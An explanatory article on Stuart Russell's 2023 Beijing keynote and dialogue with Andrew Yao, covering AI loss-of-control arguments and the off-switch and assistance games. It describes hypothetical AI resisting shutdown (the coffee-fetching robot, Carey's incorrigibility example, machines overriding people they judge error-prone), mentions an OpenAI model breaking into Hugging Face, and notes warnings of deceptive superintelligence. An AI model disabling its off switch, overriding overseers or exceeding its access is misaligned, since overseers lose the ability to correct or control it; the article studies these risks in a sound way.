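# Stuart Russell's keynote at the 2023 BAAI Conference in Beijing

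## How Russell came to speak in Beijing in June 2023

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people can keep control of advanced AI. On 10 June 2023 he spoke in Beijing at a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment, part of the yearly conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He held a public dialogue there with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

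Students know Russell chiefly through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. It is used by 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by the Tsinghua institute I-AIIG. He also directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. His 2019 book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, is about what he calls the control problem. Six weeks after his Beijing keynote, he described this problem to the US Senate as the question of how people can "maintain power, forever," over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

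Alignment, the other half of the forum's title, means making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to. The stakes are highest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Public attention in 2023 centred on large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was the most capable that spring.

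BAAI is a non-profit research laboratory. Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and other institutions founded it in November 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city of Beijing, according to Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023). Its conference began in 2019 and draws enough famous names that people in the field call it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's New Year television show, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). BAAI also builds large models, the technology under discussion at the safety forum it hosted, and it released a new open-source family of them, WuDao 3.0, at the 2023 conference.

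### Earlier links with China

Russell's arguments had been reaching Chinese scientists for at least two years before the keynote. In 2021 BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, and its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*. By early 2022, Zhang had also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. Both men were running BAAI when it hosted Russell in 2023, so they already knew his views.

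Huang had by then expressed similar worries himself. In 2021 he and Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory, published a paper with colleagues on the risks of AGI. According to Sheehan's summary in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), their central argument was that an AGI system might be able to improve itself, with each improvement making it better at the next. This could lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human abilities far behind. Without sufficient countermeasures, they argued, the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic". The paper drew heavily on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for its countermeasures. Huang, Gao and their colleagues also acknowledged that AGI safety had received little attention in China and recommended closer study of the discussion abroad.

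Sheehan points out that little of this was new. The paper mattered because of Gao, who sits on high-level government advisory bodies and is the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in a study session on AI. Ideas about AI safety also reached China through foreign researchers. Around this time Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes safe AI development with a focus on China, ran the country's first lecture series on alignment and translated Western writings on the subject to publicise it. The speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger and the writer Brian Christian, all of whom were also involved in the events of June 2023.

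Russell also had direct ties to Tsinghua. On 24 November 2022 he gave a talk for its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), where Yao was dean. Tsinghua IIIS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the notice for the talk, lists both a lecture room and a Zoom link. Its abstract already contains the core of his technical programme. According to the abstract, he would argue for revising the "standard model" of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. Machines would instead be uncertain about the objective, with the aim of making them "provably safe and beneficial by design", however capable they become. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week after the talk. Russell also sat on the academic committee of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

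Despite these contacts, extreme risks stayed on the margins of Chinese debate until ChatGPT, in Sheehan's judgement. Many Chinese researchers who worked on AI safety studied robustness (whether a system stays reliable on unusual inputs) or interpretability (what goes on inside it), and paid less attention to Russell's subject, how to specify a machine's goals. Government concern was narrower still. An expert committee of the science ministry called in September 2021 for AI to remain under human control, but the AI regulations that followed dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and their safety evaluations focused on politically sensitive or socially harmful content.

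### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Russell signed it, but no laboratory announced a pause. Some readers thought the letter called for a ban on AI research, and Russell spent part of the spring correcting them. In a World Economic Forum podcast he explained that the technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so a pause on more powerful models would let regulation catch up.

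The letter's Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, who told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* that companies were rushing into large models while few of them talked about preventing the risks. Zeng thought a six-month pause was necessary but too short. On 13 April, Russell made his case to Chinese readers in a *Beijing News* interview with Chen Yikai, titled "Why I called for a moratorium on giant AI experiments". In May, the Tsinghua governance institute featured his position on its website. I-AIIG's *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023) quotes him as saying that he had asked Microsoft whether its system now had internal goals of its own and was told, "We haven't the faintest idea."

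Tegmark also addressed the same misunderstanding in Beijing. He told the conference that the letter would leave almost all the research presented there unaffected and would "mainly be a pause for some Western companies right now". That probably made the letter easier for a Chinese audience to accept. It also meant that Chinese laboratories, which were behind, could applaud a pause while giving up little themselves, so their sympathy is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit that applied to them.

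On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who ran another Tsinghua institute. Signatories had only to agree that the danger was real, not to endorse a specific policy as they had in the earlier letter, so someone like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could sign while his company continued its work.

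### The conference

Tegmark and Krueger arrived early, and Zhang hosted them at Tsinghua on 8 June for a discussion of AI risk (Tsinghua AIR, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks*, 2023). The conference began the next morning, Friday 9 June, in the Zhongguancun technology district. It almost certainly ended on 10 June, although China Policy gives its dates as 9 to 11 June. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), published after the event, reports that it closed on 10 June, and Longport's advance notice gives the same two days.

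Safety was only part of the agenda. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, welcomed ChatGPT in his Friday speech as the start of a new industrial revolution. According to the account translated in CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, he said that new forms of machine intelligence, including "superintelligence", would become more valuable and more disruptive. He closed by calling for international cooperation so that AI would benefit society.

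The main disagreement with the safety speakers came that same morning from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. The Chinese technology outlet PingWest (品玩) published a rough transcript of his video talk in *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023). LeCun argued that a large language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and that each piece has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 pieces and less than 1 per cent after 500. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix these systems and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, though, and this assumption fails if a model notices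 and corrects its own mistakes.

LeCun wanted to replace them with what he called objective-driven AI. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions that minimise a set of costs. Engineers would hard-wire some of those costs as safety guardrails. He admitted that nobody had yet built the whole design, and compared asking whether superintelligent AI can be made safe to asking an aeronautical engineer in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which did not yet exist. Once they did, decades of careful engineering made them reliable enough for two-engined aircraft to cross oceans. He accepted that there were risks but thought engineering could deal with them. He agreed that superintelligence in the form of today's language models would be frightening, because such models are not controllable.

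Zhu Jun, BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, then asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as intended. LeCun replied that designing it would take a lot of careful engineering but was "a fairly straightforward task", and that one mistake would not let a system escape and take over the world. Russell's research, by contrast, starts from the belief that people cannot reliably write down the objective they want a powerful machine to optimise, which is roughly what LeCun's design requires. The turbojet comparison supports LeCun only if people can survive and learn from the early failures, as they did with aircraft.

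Tegmark spoke after LeCun on the same stage. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (Global Times, 2023) reports that he addressed "the forum on Friday". This was the main session, since the safety forum met on Saturday and PingWest's transcript shows him speaking in the main session and referring to Russell as a speaker still to come. He argued that a species can lose control when it meets something more intelligent than itself, and that once governments accept this, the contest between America and China looks less like an arms race than a "suicide race". As a technical remedy, he proposed mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers would extract what the network had learned and rebuild it in a form they could prove safe. A superintelligent system could write the proof, because checking a proof is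 much easier than finding one. Russell also insists on proof, but he wants to change what people build, while Tegmark wants to open up systems that already exist.

Altman opened the safety forum by video on Saturday morning, in his first speech to a Chinese audience. He said AGI systems might surpass human expertise in nearly every field within a decade, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of countries cooperating on a dangerous technology. He asked for shared international standards and verifiable ways of building trust between countries, and he wanted Chinese researchers to help solve alignment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) noted that ChatGPT was not available in China at the time.

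Hinton closed the day with a talk called "Two Paths to Intelligence", the same title as a lecture he had given in Cambridge on 25 May. Much of it concerned "mortal computation", in which a learned program depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and so uses far less energy, but cannot be copied exactly to another machine. He then warned that superintelligence might come much sooner than he used to think and would be very good at deceiving people. He said he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. He took some comfort in the fact that people build these systems, which may therefore lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors.

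Russell's centre's annual report, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (Russell, 2023), lists "multiple meetings in Beijing" with senior academics and government officials for 8 to 10 June. The report is dated 31 May, so these meetings were still planned. Tsinghua's I-AIIG (2023) confirms one of the academic meetings, a discussion on 9 June chaired by its vice dean, Liang Zheng. Russell argued there that a framework for governing AI needs a clear goal and international cooperation. Whether he also met officials is unconfirmed.

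It is also somewhat unclear what form his appearance on the Saturday took. Longport's programme has Russell in conversation with Yao and lists no separate keynote. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), a news report dated the same day, treats the dialogue as the event and attributes further remarks to Russell "at the meeting", but gives no lecture title. Synced summarises his views in three sentences, also without a title. These accounts establish that the dialogue took place. Russell may also have given a separate keynote, but they do not confirm it.

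## What Russell told the forum about losing control of AI

Nobody appears to have published a transcript of what Russell said on 10 June. A recording may exist, since Longport announced live streams of the forum on Weibo, WeChat and an app. The press paid more attention to other speakers. PingWest printed a rough transcript of LeCun's talk, and Global Times did not mention Russell in its report on the conference.

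The fullest account comes from Wallstreetcn. Its English version reads like a machine translation from Chinese, so the wording is not Russell's and a few sentences make little sense. It also runs his remarks together without showing which were replies to Yao. Concordia AI, which co-hosted and moderated the forum, summed up the dialogue in one sentence of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*.

Synced reports that Russell said AI could greatly improve life or destroy civilisation, that companies should rethink how they develop it and that governments should regulate it. The same points appear in the same order in *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI*, a summary by CITRIS, a University of California institute, of a lecture he gave in Berkeley on 5 April. Synced may have borrowed from that summary, so it adds less than it seems to, and Wallstreetcn is the main evidence for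 what he said in Beijing. Russell's lectures, slides and testimony from April to July 2023 fill in much of the reasoning, but he may not have presented all of it in Beijing.

### A technology nobody can explain

According to Wallstreetcn, Russell told the forum that AGI did not yet exist and that large language models were only one piece of the puzzle. He said he did not know what the finished puzzle would look like or which pieces were missing. He added that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not really answer questions, because they did not understand the world.

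*Safe AI* (Russell, 2023), his slides from the previous month, helps to explain this. It contrasts two approaches to building an intelligent machine. In deep learning, engineers gradually adjust the internal numbers of a large network that turns inputs into behaviour until the behaviour improves. In the older knowledge-based approach, the machine stores knowledge about the world, estimates the world's current state and works through possible futures before it acts. Such a machine answers a question by consulting its stored knowledge, whereas a language model produces words that are likely to come next, and nobody can point to the facts it consulted, if it consulted any. This is probably what Russell meant by not answering.

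UC Davis course slides introducing Russell's ideas include an example from an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly stated that an elephant is bigger than a cat. When then asked which is not bigger than the other, it replied that neither was bigger. A machine that looked up the animals' sizes should not contradict itself this way. Still, one mistake on an awkwardly worded question is weak evidence that the model lacked this information, because a system can store a fact and fail to use it.

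Russell's complaint about engineering is stronger, and it does not depend on what "understanding" means. He said that aircraft engineers can connect the shape of an aircraft and its engines to the property they want, which is that it stays in the air. Nobody can do this for a large language model. (The English version of Wallstreetcn's report ends this passage by calling AI a "deeper science", which hardly follows and is probably a translation error.)

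The lift on an aircraft's wing is ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In level flight, lift must equal the aircraft's weight, so an engineer who knows the largest value C can take can calculate the slowest safe speed before anyone builds the aircraft. Developers have no comparable formula for working out from the billions of numbers inside a language model whether it has a property such as "will never help someone make a weapon". They have to test the model and hope that their tests resemble what users will do.

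But the Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone had a full theory of lift, and relied heavily on wind-tunnel tests. The theory of AI could also come later. LeCun's turbojet comparison the day before had relied on the same hope.

Russell's own research group had already shown how badly testing can mislead. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, published the result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. To plan its moves, the new program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

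The attacker wins with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring of its own, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and it loses the whole ring. Beginners learn to watch for surrounded groups, but this weakness in KataGo had not shown up in years of superhuman play. People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

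Further training did not remove the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including training KataGo on the attack and changing the type of network. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The attackers had unusually good access to KataGo, and a lost game of Go harms nobody. But although KataGo had simple rules, a clear goal and a huge record of success, its makers could not predict when it would fail.

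### From a wrong objective to a loss of control

According to Wallstreetcn, Russell worried most that technology companies seemed to be competing without restraint. They had already said they would keep developing more powerful systems whatever the risks. People could then lose control of the world and their own future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

Russell had called this comparison the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only if people let them. Humans gained this position through intelligence, since gorillas are much stronger. Russell also said on a World Economic Forum podcast that systems as intelligent as people would almost certainly be more capable than people.

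The gorilla comparison shows that a less intelligent species can lose control, but it does not explain why machines would take control from the people who built them. Gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would want, and Hinton drew some comfort from this difference later the same day. Russell's explanation starts from the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective. Wallstreetcn does not report that he discussed this model in Beijing, but it was central to what he said elsewhere that spring.

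Objectives are the weak point because people have to specify them and can get them wrong. "The machines don't dream them up by themselves," Russell told the Commonwealth Club of California, as quoted in *Beyond Chat GPT, Russell on AI* (2023). *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) had already argued that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" outside the laboratory, because people find it so hard to state objectives completely and correctly.

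A more capable machine will not necessarily make fewer mistakes or do less damage, as an invented example shows. A hospital has 100 staff hours to divide between shortening its waiting list and careful diagnosis. Each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before, so suppose the benefit to patients is √a + √b, where a is the hours spent on the waiting list and b the hours on diagnosis. The managers tell a machine only to shorten the waiting list.

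| What the machine can do | Hours on waiting list | Hours on diagnosis | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| Move 20 hours | 40 | 60 | 14.1 |
| Move every hour | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The weak machine makes patients better off, which gives the managers good reason to trust it with more, but the powerful machine pursues the same objective and leaves patients worse off than they were at the start. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Under certain conditions, endlessly optimising an objective that omits something people value drives the total value arbitrarily low. The result assumes that nobody corrects the objective along the way.

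A machine may have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Russell made this argument to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. In his example, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and a person will switch it off with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If it can disable the person first, it succeeds for certain. However small p is, the robot does better by disabling the person, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so. LeCun thought that only incompetent engineers would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective and a way to add more later. But a machine that expects a new safeguard to interfere with its current goal has the same reason to block the change.

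The argument assumes a machine that makes plans, knows about the off switch and can do something about it. It did not obviously apply to the language models of 2023, which developers had trained mainly to predict text. In his lecture *How Not To Destroy The World With AI* (Russell, 2023), Russell answered that people write with goals, such as persuading or selling. A network trained to imitate them may therefore acquire similar goals, and nobody would know. He could not show that this had happened, but much of his concern was that the developers could not rule it out.

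In the abstract for the same lecture, which Bay Area Science (2023) printed, Russell maintained that the hopeful and fearful views of AI are both right but concern completely different kinds of machine. The fearful view applies to machines that optimise arbitrary objectives. Russell wanted to replace machines of this kind, and he did not conclude that advanced AI must end in disaster.

### The dialogue with Yao

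According to Wallstreetcn, Yao argued that people have to solve their own problems before they think about how to control AI. He asked how society could stop someone from building a powerful machine that sacrifices other people to its owner's goals. He said nobody should assume that machines are fair. If a machine tries to change how people behave, he said, its owner might be the one who wants that change and has hidden the intention in a complicated program.

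This is a difficulty for Russell's framing of the control problem. He asks how "we" can keep power over machines, as if people were all on one side. If engineers solved his problem and could build a machine that always did what its owner wanted, a dictator or a fraudster could use it against everyone else, and Yao's problem would be worse.

Russell had addressed the difficulty in *Human Compatible*, where he imagined a household robot that is perfectly loyal to its owner. When her meeting with the UN secretary-general clashes with her wedding anniversary dinner, the robot delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell concluded that a machine has to consider everyone its actions affect. That requires a way to weigh people's interests against each other, and people have never agreed on one.

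Russell also differed from Yao on how machines might change behaviour. Yao was thinking of an owner with a hidden purpose, but Russell thought no such purpose was necessary and often used social media as an example. A company tells an algorithm to get as many clicks as possible. The algorithm can show people what they like, but it can also gradually change what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues, demonstrated the effect with simulated users. It shows that such manipulation is possible but leaves open how much of it happens on real platforms.

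Yao's last reported point was that the present was an important window, in which people urgently needed to agree on how to govern AI before AGI existed and an arms race began. Concordia AI supports this account, reporting that the two men discussed how to make AI's decisions reflect everyone's interests and how to achieve international cooperation before an arms race over AGI.

No source identifies Russell's replies. The closest substitute is what he told the governance institute at Tsinghua the day before: AI developers and researchers still lacked experience of making policy and supervising technology, as I-AIIG reports. He shared Yao's concern about a race. Two years later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he spoke of a race already under way and hoped that people could reduce "the arms race mentality where everyone is trying to be the first" to build superintelligent machines,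 according to Yicai's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*.

### How the claims have held up

Russell's remark about understanding has aged worst. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős, who raised the question in 1946, conjectured that for n points the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with another AI model, Fable, had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample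 extremely quickly but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

These systems have answered questions that defeated mathematicians for decades, so it is hard to maintain that they do not answer questions, though one can still insist that proving theorems is not the same as understanding the world. Russell was speaking of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and his view that language models were only one piece of the puzzle may still be right, because developers have since added a good deal to them. Either way, his warning does not depend on machines lacking understanding. The missing pieces were a reason to think people had time to prepare, and fewer are missing now.

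His point about guarantees has held up much better. At the forum, BAAI's dean Huang Tiejun also argued that people knew very little about how to build safe AI. Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Yao made a similar argument in July 2025, saying that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. The mathematical successes have not changed this, because a proof of a theorem gives no assurance about what the machine that found it will do next.

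The clearest recent evidence is the *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

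Russell was also right about competition in 2023, but companies have since changed what they say. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be good, but that a pause would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for "voluntary slowdowns" until there were shared safety standards, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

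Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. These are large concessions to the view Russell argued for in Beijing, but a company that fears its rivals has a motive to ask for rules that bind them too.

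Some writers believe the loss of control has already begun. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels points to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. The incident is evidence that a developer can fail to contain its own system. But Russell's gorilla example illustrates a much worse outcome, a general and permanent loss of power, and a single break-in is weak evidence that this has started.

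## The remedy he proposed: machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy starts with the definition of AI. Under the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can achieve its own objectives. In the slides he used a month before Beijing, Russell set a different target: a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions can achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in people's heads, so a machine of this kind has to find out what they are. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for building one:

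1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What the machine learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank whole futures, including risky ones. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests and even doing nothing. The first principle rules out a separate survival instinct. The novelist Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence, but Russell calls such a law "strictly unnecessary" in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. A machine that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order.

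No report of the Beijing talk mentions these principles. The closest passage in Wallstreetcn's report is his comparison with aircraft engineering, which conveys the goal of his programme but not his method. I-AIIG's account of his visit the day before covers only governance. He probably presented the remedy at the forum, since he had described it to a Tsinghua audience seven months earlier, but the details below come from his papers and other talks.

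The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, is the unusual one. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines could not be certain about the state of the world, but still assumed that the objective was certain. Russell concedes that uncertainty about the objective changes the machine's behaviour only if people can still give it new information. Otherwise, the machine can average the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were fixed.

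### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into mathematics. Russell was one of the authors, and he now calls their model an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person (H, for human) and the machine (R, for robot).
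- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the two players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ.
- Θ is the set of preferences the person might have. Her actual preferences are one member of it, θ, which only she can see.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for those actions in that state. Both players receive the same reward, and it depends on her θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ) gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
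- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and collect the reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward, with the reward at step t discounted by γᵗ. Because the players share the reward, both can gain if the person teaches and the machine learns, even though nobody instructs them to.

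Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she barely prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two of them. A machine that sees her do this, and assumes she is acting as if alone, learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it began with all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. She does better to make one of each. They are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but the machine can infer that she is nearly indifferent, and it then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

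### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the model to examine when a machine will let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to her, U, only she knows. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose that, as far as the machine knows, U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60. Acting at once is then worth the average, 10. If the machine waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action whenever U is positive, which happens 60 per cent of the time, with an average value of 30. Otherwise she switches the machine off and the result is 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which beats both alternatives. The extra 8 comes from the harm she prevents, a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 on average.

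The result does not depend on these numbers. Waiting for a person who never errs yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average must therefore be at least the average of U and at least 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality is strict whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. A machine that is fairly confident its action is good still gains by waiting, as long as it could be wrong.

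The gain depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning were to cut the power half the time, waiting would be worth 5 and the machine would do better to act at once. People are more reliable than lightning, but they do make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. A person who was always wrong would block every good action and allow every bad one, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is now worth

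18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This falls below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Above that value, the machine calculates that it would serve her better by ignoring her.

Sometimes that is the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. They also study a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, so the same overall error rate does less damage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In all these versions, though, the machine's behaviour depends on its own estimate of how often the person errs, so a machine that underrates people will override them when they are right.

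### Objections and replies

The machine stops deferring to the person once it is sure of U. If it is certain that U is 10, acting is worth 10, while deferring to someone who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth only 9.5. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly conclude that, when people have limited rationality, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

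One reply is that a machine's certainty is dangerous only when the machine is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tell designers to represent uncertainty accurately, warning that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is useless. But a machine that keeps learning about people becomes more certain, so its reason to defer weakens as it becomes more capable. The researchers also admit that their model gives the machine only one source of information, the person at the switch. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

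The theorem also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming mistake breaks this assumption. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ, but both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action even if someone orders it to switch off. In 5 per cent of all cases that action is really worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the average outcome is negative.

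The machine's prior, the probabilities it starts with, can cause the same trouble even without a bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. For the first shape the next block must go beside them, and for the second it can go beside them or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts her block beside the stack. Someone who wanted the second shape would do that half the time, so her move raises the robot's probability for the first shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 25 per cent, the robot reaches only 40 per cent and builds the wrong shape. She can't prevent this if b is below a third.

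Their solution is a robot that expects her to choose her actions partly to signal what she wants. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side suggests she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this lets the robot identify the right goal in one step, whatever it believed at the start. This addresses the problem of a lopsided prior, but only if the right goal is on the robot's list and some action distinguishes it from the others. It would not repair Carey's sign error.

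**Behaviour does not reveal preferences.** The third principle has a problem that more data cannot solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour as the product of what she wants and how she turns wants into actions, both of which are hidden. If she loses at chess, she may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played well, or not cared and simply moved the pieces that way. The paper proves that any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how she plans, even if the machine can predict everything she will ever do.

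Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not work here. Reversing both her wants and her way of planning gives an explanation about as simple as the true one, and the absurd explanations can be even simpler. A machine that picks a wrong explanation could pursue the opposite of what she wants.

People read each other's wishes fairly well because they share assumptions, for example that chess players usually want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to build in assumptions like these, which they call normative. Russell uses the chess example himself and agrees that the machine must account for how human minds work. Asking people what they want helps only if the machine assumes that they mostly mean what they say. The off-switch theorem likewise assumes that the person blocks harmful actions and allows good ones.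 The objection does not defeat Russell's proposal, but it does mean that designers must supply in advance part of what he hoped the machine would learn.

**People's preferences conflict and change.** The basic game has only one person, whose preferences θ are fixed, so it doesn't address Yao's worry about machines' owners. Russell and others have studied games with several people, but he lists how to weigh their interests as an open problem, including what to do about people who want others to suffer.

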